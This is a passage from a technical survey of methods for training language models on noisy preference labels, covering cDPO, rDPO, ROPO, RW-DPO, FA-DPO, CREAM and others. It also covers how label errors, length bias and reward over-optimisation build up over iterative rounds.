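Underestimating the flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, at worst as much as plain DPO does. Overestimating it is more dangerous. Once p̃ reaches 1 − η′, the recorded labels agree at least as often as the assumed noise allows, and rDPO has no finite optimum even with unlimited labels. The same happens if a developer mistakes disagreement for error. For example, if raters split 60:40 without making any mistakes and the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.4, rDPO treats the majority preference as certain.

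cDPO errs in the opposite direction, since a higher assumed rate always shrinks its margins. This makes a detail of the software easy to trip over. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes a widely used library for preference training, one setting called label_smoothing supplies the assumed rate for both losses. Raising it makes training more cautious with cDPO and more aggressive with rDPO.

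Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning η by cross-validation. If flips are random, this works even with noisy held-out labels, because the flips pull every model's accuracy towards 50% by the same factor and leave the ranking of models unchanged. If the labels are biased, cross-validation selects the η that best reproduces the bias.

### Why a model's own labels fit one rate poorly

Labels that a model or a rule assigns rarely have a single error rate, because most errors fall on close comparisons. As Luo and colleagues point out, cDPO and rDPO treat every comparison alike. In the earlier example, three quarters of the pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 2%, and the rest are hard, with a flip rate of 42%, for an average of 12%. If 90% of sincere raters agree on each pair, the correct margin at β = 0.1 is 22 for all pairs. Plain DPO gives 20.3 on the easy pairs and 2.6 on the hard ones. rDPO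 with the correct average rate overcorrects the easy pairs, giving them an infinite margin, and only raises the margin on the hard ones to 3.4.

The average flip rate also changes with the pairs being labelled. In the noisy-judge model used earlier, a judge that mislabels 25% of random pairs mislabels only 4% of pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses. A developer who measured η on random pairs and then trained on best-and-worst pairs would overestimate it by a factor of about six. When labels depend on which model wrote the response, the flip rate changes as the two models converge in quality.

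A judge's errors are often not independent. If it favours long responses, its errors all push the model towards longer ones, and no value of η describes them. Xu and colleagues use a loss with a flip rate estimated for each pair. It ignores a pair whose estimated rate is one half and reverses the label when the rate is higher. Neither cDPO nor rDPO can do this.

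## Estimating which pairs are mislabelled

cDPO and rDPO apply one correction to every pair. A developer who knew which labels were wrong could instead drop, weaken or reverse only those. Nobody can observe the errors directly, so each method relies on a sign that often accompanies them. The trained model may contradict the label, the pair may have features that make mistakes likely, two scorers may disagree about it, or the labeller may report low confidence.

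### When the trained model contradicts the label

A model tends to learn general patterns before it memorises individual labels, so a label that goes against those patterns is suspect. How suspect depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose that the model ranks a share a of pairs correctly and that its mistakes are independent of the flips. It contradicts a label either because the model is right and the label is flipped, with probability aη, or because the model is wrong and the label is right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − η). The share of contradicted labels that are flipped is therefore

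aη / (aη + (1 − a)(1 − η)).

This share exceeds one half only if a is greater than 1 − η. At a flip rate of 10%, a label the model contradicts is more likely to be wrong than right only if the model ranks more than 90% of pairs correctly. If the model is 70% accurate, only 21% of the labels it contradicts are flipped at η = 0.1, 37% at η = 0.2 and 50% at η = 0.3. Accuracy of about 70% is realistic. When Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback without added flips, it agreed with 68% of held-out labels, even though they had removed close pairs from the test set.

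Even a perfectly accurate model would mistake some sincere minority opinions for flips. Luo and colleagues prove that recovering every flip from one label per pair requires reward differences of about log n, where n is the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, the differences must be about 9.9, so large that no more than one sincere rater in 20,000 would disagree with the majority on any pair.

### ROPO's bounded weight and filter

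ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, alternates between training with a modified loss and removing suspect pairs. The loss is

(4α/(1 + α)²) × [−log σ(βh) + ασ(−βh)].

The first term in the brackets is the DPO loss and the second is the noise-tolerant loss σ(−βh), which cannot exceed 1. The factor in front scales the gradient weights so that the largest is 1. Liang and colleagues used α = 14 in their main experiments. The table shows each pair's weight as a multiple of the weight of an untrained pair.

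| Implicit reward difference, βh | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the model agrees with the label) | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 1.9 | 0.40 |
| −6 (the model strongly disagrees) | 2.0 | 0.26 |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts, while ROPO favours pairs on which the model has no clear preference. ROPO still gives strongly contradicted pairs about a quarter of its peak weight, because its loss includes a DPO term.

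The full procedure has four steps.

1. Train the model with this loss.
2. Compute the loss on every pair and remove the 20% with the largest losses.
3. For each removed pair, sample three new responses to the prompt and pair each with both original responses, always labelling the original as chosen. Of these six pairs, add the one with the smallest loss.
4. Return to step 1 with the new dataset.

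On TL;DR with Llama-2-7B, Liang and colleagues found that flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth with the largest ROPO losses, but only about 34% of the fifth with the largest DPO losses. These figures probably come from the run with 20% of labels flipped, since in the other noisy run a random fifth would already contain 40% flipped pairs, more than DPO's 34%. If so, filtering out the fifth with the largest ROPO losses lowers the flip rate in the remaining data from 20% to 10%, but also removes a tenth of the correct pairs. Filtering by DPO loss would lower the flip rate only to 16.5%.

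The gap between 60% and 34% must come from training rather than from how the two losses score pairs. Both losses fall steadily as h rises, so for any one model they put the pairs in the same order and remove the same fifth. The model trained with ROPO's loss had fitted fewer of the flipped labels, so more of them still contradicted its ranking of the responses.

The loss also accounts for most of the final improvement in the one experiment that separates the components. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate was 82.7%. Changing the loss raised it to 86.3%, adding the filter raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs lowered it to 87.7%. These figures do not support Liang and colleagues' description of the filter as the most effective part.

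ROPO had the highest win rate in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and flip rate, and flipping 40% of the labels never lowered its win rate by more than 3.4 points. Its lead on TL;DR was large even without added flips (79.0% against DPO's 63.0% for Mistral-7B). Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the dataset's labels are wrong. But the extra pairs from step 3 could raise ROPO's score even if every original label were correct. Step 3 labels these pairs by source, always favouring the dataset's summaries over the model's, and the evaluation then compares the model's summaries with the dataset's.

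### A separate weight for every pair

RW-DPO (October 2026), from Luo and colleagues, estimates a reliability weight w for each pair, defined as the probability that its label reports the true preference. The loss is

−log[wσ(βh) + (1 − w)σ(−βh)] + penalty(w).

A weight of w = 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ removes the pair's influence and 0 reverses its label. Without the penalty, the best weight would be 0 for every pair that the model ranks opposite to its label, so any ranking could be made to fit the data by reversing the labels that disagree with it. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises as w falls, but it levels off, so a label can still be fully reversed when the model disagrees with it very strongly.

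Training alternates between the weights and the model.

1. Train with plain DPO and set every w to 1.
2. Divide each pair's implicit reward difference, taken in the direction of its label, by a robust estimate of the standard deviation across the dataset. Call the result z.
3. Keep w = 1 if z is at least −c, where c is a chosen cut-off. Otherwise set w to (1 − e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−|z|)). This simplified form applies to the first update; later updates can lower w further.
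4. Train the model with the new weights and return to step 2.

Margins grow during training, so without dividing by the standard deviation, a fixed threshold would flag more pairs each time. With c = 0.85, the value in the language-model experiments, the first update gives a weight of 0.91 at z = −1 and 0.60 at z = −3. Under those settings the weights of flagged pairs stay above one half, so the method reduced the influence of suspect labels without reversing any.

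Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with some labels flipped at random. A reward model compared each method's responses with those of DPO trained on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Loss | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
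|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

These results are impressive, but the detection behind them was weak. RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the correct ones, so between 24% and 50% of the pairs it flagged were actually flipped, depending on the flip rate. A model with about 70% accuracy should give almost exactly that range.

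PLC-DPO uses each pair's standardised margin to estimate whether the label is clean, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. Luo and colleagues found that the share of its correction that fell on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate, as it would if the correction were applied at random. PLC-DPO still did as well as RW-DPO, so finding the flipped pairs cannot explain its success. More likely, both methods reduce the influence of contradicted pairs in general, whether the labels are wrong or merely hard to fit. This would also explain why both beat DPO even when no flips were added.

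Luo and colleagues ran simulations using a linear model with known preferences and measured the angle between the estimated preference direction and the true one. Detection worked when 5–10% of labels were flipped, all on pairs with an obvious winner. RW-DPO found 95% of the flips and flagged only 0.8% of correct pairs. The angle fell from 0.150 with DPO to 0.092, close to the 0.078 obtained with correct labels. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, RW-DPO reduced the angle only from 0.591 to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for correct labels. The initial DPO model had learned this bias, so it agreed with many of the flipped labels.

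### Limiting the influence of contradicted pairs

Dr. DPO and *CompassDPO* also reduce the influence of pairs whose labels are unlikely under the model, but they do this within each batch instead of storing a weight for every pair. Dr. DPO (Wu et al., 2024) replaces the average loss of a batch with −β′ log(average of exp(−loss/β′)). With β′ = 1, exp(−loss) is σ(βh), the label's probability under the model. A pair whose label has a very low probability adds almost nothing to the average, so it has little effect on the update.

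*CompassDPO* (March 2026) uses two controls. After the first 30% of training, it mixes the loss for a few pairs with the loss for the reversed label:

(1 − w) × [−log σ(βh)] + w × [−log σ(−βh)].

The method chooses w for each pair by how much lower the reversed loss is than the original loss, a difference that equals −βh. Only the most strongly contradicted pairs in the batch receive a positive w, and the average w cannot exceed 0.3. The second control reduces the loss of the 30% of pairs with the largest losses part of the way to the threshold, which limits their influence without removing them.

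The paper tested both methods on PKU-SafeRLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and randomly flipped preference labels. Dr. DPO was the strongest baseline throughout. The unsafe share is the proportion of responses that MD-Judge, one of the two safety classifiers, marked as unsafe.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, 0% flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
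| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| *CompassDPO* | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

Dr. DPO and *CompassDPO* have most of their advantage over DPO before any labels are flipped. Flipping labels lowers the win rate by 2.4 points for DPO, 4.5 for Dr. DPO and 4.8 for *CompassDPO*, and raises the unsafe share by 12, 15 and 9 points respectively. Both methods clearly work better than DPO on this dataset, but the experiment gives little evidence that their performance declines more slowly as labels get worse.

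Capping large losses helped more on its own than mixing in the reversed label, which is the control that tries to identify wrong labels. Too large a mixing budget harmed training, and the paper suggests this is because the method then also mixes labels for pairs that are merely difficult or nearly tied.

### Predicting flips from the features of a pair

FA-DPO (December 2025), from Xu and colleagues, uses evidence other than the model's disagreement. A logistic regression predicts a flip rate ε for each pair from features such as response length, and the loss is

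−log[(1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh)].

This is the likelihood of the recorded label when the flip rate varies by pair. Training first fits the regression in a warm-up, then alternates between the regression and the language model. The loss also gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts. At ε = 0.2, the weight at βh = −3 is 0.40 of its value for an untrained pair, the same as ROPO's, but at −6 it has dropped to 0.02.

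Warm-up matters because the loss has two equally good solutions. Reversing every preference and replacing every ε with 1 − ε leaves the loss unchanged, so a model that ranks all pairs backwards and estimates that most labels are flipped fits the data just as well. Luo and colleagues note the same symmetry in RW-DPO, which breaks it with the penalty and the initial DPO training. On HH_Golden, whose chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different distributions, FA-DPO's accuracy with 20% of labels flipped was 77–85% without warm-up and 97–99% with it.

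The theory doesn't remove this dependence on a good start. One theorem shows that FA-DPO recovers the clean solution if the flip rates are correct, and the other shows that the regression converges to the correct flip rates if the model's preferences are correct. In practice, training has to learn the flip rates and the preferences from the same labels.

In the tests, Xu and colleagues used a second logistic model to calculate a flip probability for every pair, then flipped the labels of pairs above 0.8. They gave FA-DPO only the length features, to imitate a developer who does not know the full cause of the errors. With 40% of labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of HH_Golden pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for DPO. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 70.8% and 51.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, the win rate against the same model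 before preference training was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO.

The design favours FA-DPO because the flips followed a rule of the same mathematical form as the one FA-DPO fits, and no other method could use the features. If flips were random, the features would carry no information and every pair would get the same ε.

### When two scorers disagree

Self-rewarding training offers a further source of evidence, because each round leaves behind an earlier model that can also score responses. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use this to decide how far to trust the labels. The current model writes several responses to each prompt. Both it and the previous model rank them by implicit reward, and the agreement between the rankings gives a consistency rate C. The loss on a pair labelled by the current model is

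C × [−log σ(βh)] + (1 − C) × [−log σ(−βh)],

with β = 1 in the paper. This is cDPO with an assumed flip rate of 1 − C, except that the rate comes from the models' rankings instead of a guess.

Wang and colleagues derive the loss by adding to DPO a penalty of strength λ for moving away from a 50:50 preference. This gives C = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ), which falls from 1 with no penalty towards ½ as λ grows without limit, so CREAM can weaken a label but never reverse it. They also prove that alternating between labelling and training converges, though the model could converge on an incorrect preference, such as favouring long responses.

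Agreement between two scorers is informative only if they make different mistakes. We can take two scorers of the kind used earlier, each of which mislabels 25% of random pairs, and vary how much of the error variance they share.

| Shared part of the error | Pairs on which they agree | Wrong labels among those |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 12.5% |
| Half | 77% | 17.5% |
| All | 100% | 25% |

The more successive models agree, the less useful comparing them is for filtering out mislabelled pairs. They are likely to share many of their errors, because each model starts from the weights of the last and may have trained on its labels. CREAM can then detect mainly mistakes that change from round to round, such as arbitrary choices between two good responses, which is the case Wang and colleagues had in mind. They report that CREAM improved reward consistency and benchmark performance.

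Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare a model's verdict when prompted to act as a judge with the same model's implicit reward. In ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48–52% of pairs in each of three rounds.

If the two scorers' mistakes are independent, they can disagree on half of the pairs only if at least one scorer is no better than chance. Keeping only the pairs on which a good scorer agrees with a random one would discard half of the data and leave the error rate unchanged. The other explanation is that the two scorers have opposite biases, for example about length.

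Zhou and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement reflects progress. The implicit reward largely reproduces the previous round's labels, so on old pairs the disagreement is mostly between the new judge and the old one, and the new judge may be better. But even a better judge would disagree with half of the old labels only if those labels had been close to random.

Their method trains the two scorers to agree. For each pair, the loss is

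[DPO loss, if both scorers favour the same response] + α × (consistency loss).

When one scorer's confidence exceeds a threshold, the consistency loss pulls the other's prediction towards the first's and also pushes it away from 50:50. Without that push, both scorers could satisfy the loss by predicting 50:50. The method relabels the pairs at every training step, so the labels follow the scorers' current predictions.

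Training scorers to agree makes their agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct, since one can copy the other's bias. To counter two known biases, Zhou and colleagues average the judge's verdict over two prompts and both response orders, and subtract a penalty for length. After three rounds with 4,000 prompts each, they report a 14% improvement in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The model also became better at predicting preferences, which suggests that the scorers did more than copy each other. The win-rate improvement reflects the whole method, including the bias corrections, not just the consistency filter.

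### When the labeller reports its confidence

A judge can also give a probability, such as 70% for the first response, instead of a bare verdict. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (GDPO), use this probability p̂ directly. They replace the probability of each response with a weighted geometric mean of both, and the weights turn the DPO loss into

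−log σ(β(2p̂ − 1)h).

At p̂ = 1 this is plain DPO, and at p̂ = 0.5 the pair has no effect. At p̂ = 0.7, a pair the model has not yet trained on has 40% of its usual weight.

One could instead use p̂ in cDPO to give each pair its own amount of smoothing. cDPO and GDPO have the same gradient at h = 0 but then diverge. With β = 0.1 and p̂ = 0.7, cDPO stops at a margin of 8.5 and pulls larger margins back, while GDPO keeps raising the margin at a declining rate. In the GDPO experiments, cDPO did worse than plain DPO. This is consistent with the idea that pulling margins back does more harm than good for text generation, although it may give a more accurate estimate of the judge's uncertainty.

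*Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA, 2024) starts from a small set of human labels, takes later labels from the model's implicit reward, and smooths only those in which the model has low confidence. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a separate estimator, runs it several times with random parts of the network switched off, and favours pairs for which the estimator's predictions vary little.

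Low confidence is a good guide to near-ties, where judges make most of their random errors, but it does not reveal a systematic bias. A judge that always favours long answers will be most confident when the lengths differ most, so weighting pairs by confidence gives the most weight to those the bias affects most.

### Why published comparisons conflict

ROPO, *CompassDPO* and FA-DPO each outperform the other methods in most or all comparisons in their own papers, but the results for shared baselines differ widely from paper to paper. The table shows how many points each method's win rate was above or below DPO's with 20% of labels flipped.

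| Test | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | −22.6 | −1.7 | +2.4 |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | +5.0 | +6.6 | +35.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | +9.7 | −1.5 | +9.2 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | −5.1 | +4.9 | – |
| *CompassDPO*, Pythia-2.8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | +0.7 | +0.9 | – |

cDPO ranges from far worse than DPO to clearly better. Part of the first result may be an implementation problem. In their appendix, Liang and colleagues print the cDPO loss with the larger weight on the reversed label, which would train the model against the data. The better result on TL;DR suggests that this is only a misprint, but it leaves the 22.6-point gap unexplained.

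Some of the other conflicts arise because the studies flipped labels differently. Liang and colleagues flipped them at random, so the predictions of a model that learned general patterns would conflict with the flipped labels. Xu and colleagues flipped labels by a rule based on each pair's features, which a model can learn as if it were part of the preference. Its predictions then match the flipped labels and conflict with the correct ones, so any method that relies on such conflicts to find mislabelled pairs would pick the wrong ones. In their test, ROPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 70.8% without flips to 54.1% with 40% of labels flipped. With Llama-3.1-8B at the same flip rate, its win rate was 50.3%, below DPO's 56.1%. FA-DPO was designed for flips that depend on a pair's features.

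The same test shows how much results can depend on which labels are flipped. DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback with the Pythia model fell from 67.0% to 56.4% as the flip rate rose to 20%, then rose to 64.7% at a flip rate of 30%. Sampling error in 1,000 comparisons is too small to explain that increase.

### Artificial flips and a model's own labels

The experiments also differ in whether the wrong labels resemble those of iterative training.

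| Method | Evidence against a label | Labels in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| ROPO, RW-DPO, Dr. DPO, *CompassDPO* | The trained model contradicts it | Existing datasets, with random flips added |
| FA-DPO | Features of the pair | Existing datasets, with flips based on features |
| CREAM | The previous model ranks the responses differently | The model's own |
| Zhou and colleagues | The judge and the implicit reward disagree | The model's own |
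| GDPO | The judge reports low confidence | A separate AI judge's |
| SPA, uncertainty-enhanced optimisation | Low confidence or unstable predictions | The model's own |

Methods that look for contradictions between a label and the model's ranking cannot at first find errors in labels assigned by the model's own implicit reward, because the two match by construction. A contradiction can appear only after further training changes the ranking. When a separate judge assigns the labels, the model's ranking can contradict them from the start, but many of the judge's errors fall on near-ties. RW-DPO leaves these pairs at full weight because their margins are too small to cross the cut-off, and ROPO gives the most weight to pairs with margins near zero.

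## What label errors do over several rounds of training

A wrong label can affect training long after the round that used it. It changes the model's weights, and the next round usually starts from those weights and uses them as its reference model, so the penalty for departing from the reference now makes the error harder to correct. It also changes the responses the model writes, which are the ones the next round compares. If the model labels its own responses, the error can change the next labels as well.

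Errors in the labeller are the hardest to correct. If wrong labels teach a model to invent quotations, more of its responses will contain them, which gives a competent outside labeller more chances to reject them. But if the model grades its own responses and now gives invented quotations high marks, each round repeats the mistake.

### Random flips partly cancel, repeated errors add up

In the kettle pair, 60% of people prefer response A. If we train with IPO at τ = 0.1, use many labels per round and replace the reference model every round, each round adds (2p̃ − 1)/(2τ) to the margin in A's favour, where p̃ is the share of recorded labels that favour A. The table shows how often the model would choose A over B if it started with equal probabilities for both.

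| Labels in every round | p̃ | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.60 | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Random flips, η = 0.3 | 0.54 | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 30% of labels favour the longer response | 0.42 | 31% | 8% | 2% |

Random flips slow training without changing its direction. Five rounds at η = 0.3 move the model as far as two rounds without flips. The length bias moves the model in the wrong direction every round, so more rounds make the result worse. Even without label errors, repeated rounds make the model nearly certain of the majority's choice when opinion is split 60:40.

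The same contrast holds when each round supplies only one label and the model memorises it. Suppose everyone prefers one response and each label moves the margin by 5 towards the response it marks as better. If errors are independent across rounds and η = 0.1, the margin has the wrong sign 10% of the time after one round but only 2.8% of the time after three, because at least two of the three labels must be wrong. If the labeller repeats the same mistake in all three rounds, the margin reaches −15, which multiplies the odds of the worse response by about 3.3 million.

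### Three rounds with flipped labels

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested random label flips over three rounds with Llama 3.2 3B. They first fine-tuned the model on chosen responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, then trained it with DPO on 12,000 of the dataset's pairs. For each later round, the latest model wrote new responses, and UltraRM-13B, a separate reward model, scored them to form pairs. They flipped a fixed share of the labels in every round. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the trained model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with those of the fine-tuned model before DPO.

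The fifth column of the table is a rough prediction. It assumes that flips only slow training, so the lead over 50% is 1 − 2η times the lead without flips. The last column gives the results of Fu and Xue's own method, which merges earlier models into the reference.

| Flip rate | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | Predicted, round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
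| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | – | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 46.4% |

Fu and Xue attribute the falling win rates to noise that accumulates and grows from round to round. The 70% row is weak evidence for this. Most of its labels are reversed, so a model that learns from them successfully should get worse every round. The 50% row is a better test because its labels are random, so any decline would have to come from the errors themselves. After three rounds, however, its win rate was only one point below 50%.

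In round three, DPO's win rate was 1.0 to 2.4 points below the prediction at all four flip rates. This could be a small harm that accumulated over the rounds, but each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and all four results in round two were slightly above the prediction.

The clearest sign of accumulation is the decline at 10%, because other measures fell too. Between rounds two and three, the win rate on prompts from another dataset dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%, and a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's own responses dropped from 28.7% to 23.4%. The average score from UltraRM also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589. UltraRM supplied the labels, so its score would have risen if the model had simply been learning to exploit UltraRM's flaws. These figures all come from one training run, and a second run might not decline in the same way.

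### Merging earlier models into the reference

Fu and Xue make the reference model for the next round by averaging the parameters of all the models so far, with a coefficient for each, instead of using the latest model alone. To choose the coefficients, they freeze the models and minimise −log σ(β[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)]) over preference pairs, where π is the merged model. They add a term that favours spreading the coefficients over several models.

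When models differ only slightly, averaging their parameters has roughly the same effect as averaging their log-probabilities. The merged reference therefore lies between the earlier models and the latest one, and the penalty no longer preserves everything the model learned from the latest labels.

At a flip rate of 10%, the method reached a win rate of 68.4% in round three, compared with 63.7% when all models had equal coefficients. Without the extra term, the coefficients converged on a single model and the win rate was 63.0%. rDPO reached 65.9%, also better than plain DPO in any round.

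The merged reference gained 8.7 points over plain DPO at a flip rate of 10% and 6.9 points without added flips. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on the added flips, although HH-RLHF already contains some wrong labels. UltraRM provided the labels in rounds two and three, so the experiment does not test what happens when a model's own errors affect its labels.

### What the theories assume about labels

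Three papers analyse repeated rounds of training mathematically. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies IPO when each new model influences the next round's reference and samples. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIN and iterative DPO as a game between the model and a reward function. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses self-rewarding training.

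| Analysis | Source of the labels | What it predicts | If the labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Exact preference probabilities | Convergence, cycling or collapse, depending on the settings | The same results apply to the preferences that the labels express |
| Li and colleagues | A preference oracle, or text from an expert source | Convergence to an equilibrium | The theory has no separate treatment of label errors |
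| Fu and colleagues | The model's own log-probability | Growing confidence in the model's top response | The theory does not define a wrong label |

Chen and colleagues use two settings to describe what passes between rounds. The first, α, is the extent to which the reference follows the latest model instead of a fixed one. The second, λ, is the share of responses that come from the latest model. If π_0 is the fixed reference and q_t(y) is the probability that response y beats a randomly sampled one, the next model satisfies

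log π_{t+1}(y) = α log π_t(y) + (1 − α) log π_0(y) + q_t(y)/τ + a constant.

Ordinary iterative training has α = λ = 1. They prove that training converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

α + λs/(2τ) < 1,

where s grows with the strength of the preferences. Ordinary iterative training never meets this condition, because α = 1 already uses up the whole allowance.

Training can converge to a bad model. For the kettle pair with τ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the condition holds, and the model settles on choosing A 73% of the time. If 30% of the labels favour the longer response, the condition still holds, but the model settles on choosing A only 31% of the time. The theorem guarantees convergence to what the labels favour, which is the right answer only if the labels are right more often than wrong.

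Circular preferences can prevent convergence. Suppose that response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. When the model mostly writes A, training favours C, which beats A. Once it mostly writes C, training favours B. Chen and colleagues show that the model keeps cycling near an even mix of the three if α² + 0.03λ²/τ² > 1. With λ = 1, the model cycles for every α at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1 it cycles only when α is above about 0.985, so keeping the reference partly fixed prevents cycling at that τ.

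To look for cycles in real data, they took sets of four responses from HelpSteer and compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or clarity. This produced 118 circular sets and 4,924 with a consistent order. In simulations, a larger α or λ/τ made the circular sets oscillate more and the ordered sets collapse further onto one response. Choosing the quality at random helped create the cycles, and the simulations adjusted probabilities directly instead of training a language model.

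Wrong labels can also create cycles. If three responses have a clear order and each pair has one label with a 20% chance of being flipped, the three labels form a cycle 16% of the time. But new flips in the next round would produce a different pattern, so they would not keep pushing the model around the same cycle.

Li and colleagues assume that the model can represent the best policy and that their class of reward functions includes the true reward. They measure convergence with the average of the models from all rounds, which can settle while the latest model keeps cycling. At SPIN's equilibrium, the model matches the source of the dataset's text, including that source's unnecessary refusals. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's response in a pair can be worse than the model's own, and that such pairs can destabilise training. Their proposed loss keeps the reward within a fixed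 range, which limits the effect of these pairs but doesn't identify them.

Fu and colleagues use each response's log-probability under the current model as its reward. The exact optimum then raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 1, a model that gives one of two answers a probability of 60% gives it 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether the answer is right or wrong.

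Their main result is that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, while the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A poor model here means one with low confidence, because they count a round as a failure on a prompt if the model gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. The proof also assumes that this response always keeps some minimum probability and stays clearly ahead of the next most likely one. The result explains how self-rewarding training can make a model consistent, but a consistently wrong model would count as a success. The convergence proof for CREAM has the same limitation.

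### Over-optimisation when the labeller improves

Over-optimisation occurs when a model's score from the reward model used in training keeps rising while its real quality falls. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated rounds make this worse. They trained a 410-million-parameter model with PPO for four rounds, using small reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human raters. In each round it labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new small reward model on those labels.

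Over-optimisation decreased from round to round. The best results came from keeping all the old labels and restarting the language model each round from its state before PPO. The small reward model's scores moved closer to the gold model's, but the gains faded after about three rounds and a gap remained. This supports the idea that fresh, correct labels on a model's latest responses can improve an imperfect labeller.

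A language model that had over-optimised did not always recover after the labeller was repaired. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model instead of restarting, it over-optimised again in round two, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Models that restarted and combined old and new labels in the same way improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's responses losing variety after long training. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting and final models helped on average, but not in the worst cases.

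The penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so the models could drift unusually far. The labels were correct by definition, since the gold model set the standard. The experiment therefore shows that damage can persist in the weights after the labeller improves, but it does not measure the effect of wrong labels from the gold model.

### Growing length bias

A fixed outside labeller can still push training in the same direction every round. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used one such labeller, the reward model PairRM, to label responses to UltraFeedback prompts. After one round of training on other models' responses, Mistral-7B's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,623 characters. Training it on its own responses raised the average to 2,198, although PairRM chose the pairs both times. The ordinary win rate rose by 8.8 points, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.9, so much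 of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

They then varied the number of rounds while keeping the total number of pairs the same. More rounds raised peak performance but also worsened the growth in length.

Shen and colleagues suggest that PairRM labels poorly because a model's own responses are so alike. The chosen and rejected responses had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for responses from other models. This could explain more labelling errors, but random errors would favour short responses as often as long ones. A slight bias in PairRM towards longer responses would explain the growth in length better, since such a bias has most effect when two responses are nearly tied.

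Their loss, AIPO, takes the reference model's opinion into account. Let s be the reference's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The main part of the loss is

−log σ(β(h − as)), with a > 0.

A second term rewards a high probability for the chosen response. At the start of a round, when h = 0, the main part gives a pair the weight βσ(aβs), which is 0.88β if aβs is 2 and 0.12β if it is −2. Labels that match the reference's ranking thus have more influence than labels that conflict with it. This reduces the effect of the conflicting labels, but it would strengthen any bias that the reference shares with the labeller.

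In the experiments, the loss gave better results than DPO at the same response length. With Mistral-7B, the final model's answers averaged 2,423 characters, compared with 2,736 for another team's iterative DPO model trained with PairRM. The 2,423-character average was still longer than after a single round of DPO, so the loss slowed the growth in length but did not stop it.

### Restarting from the initial model

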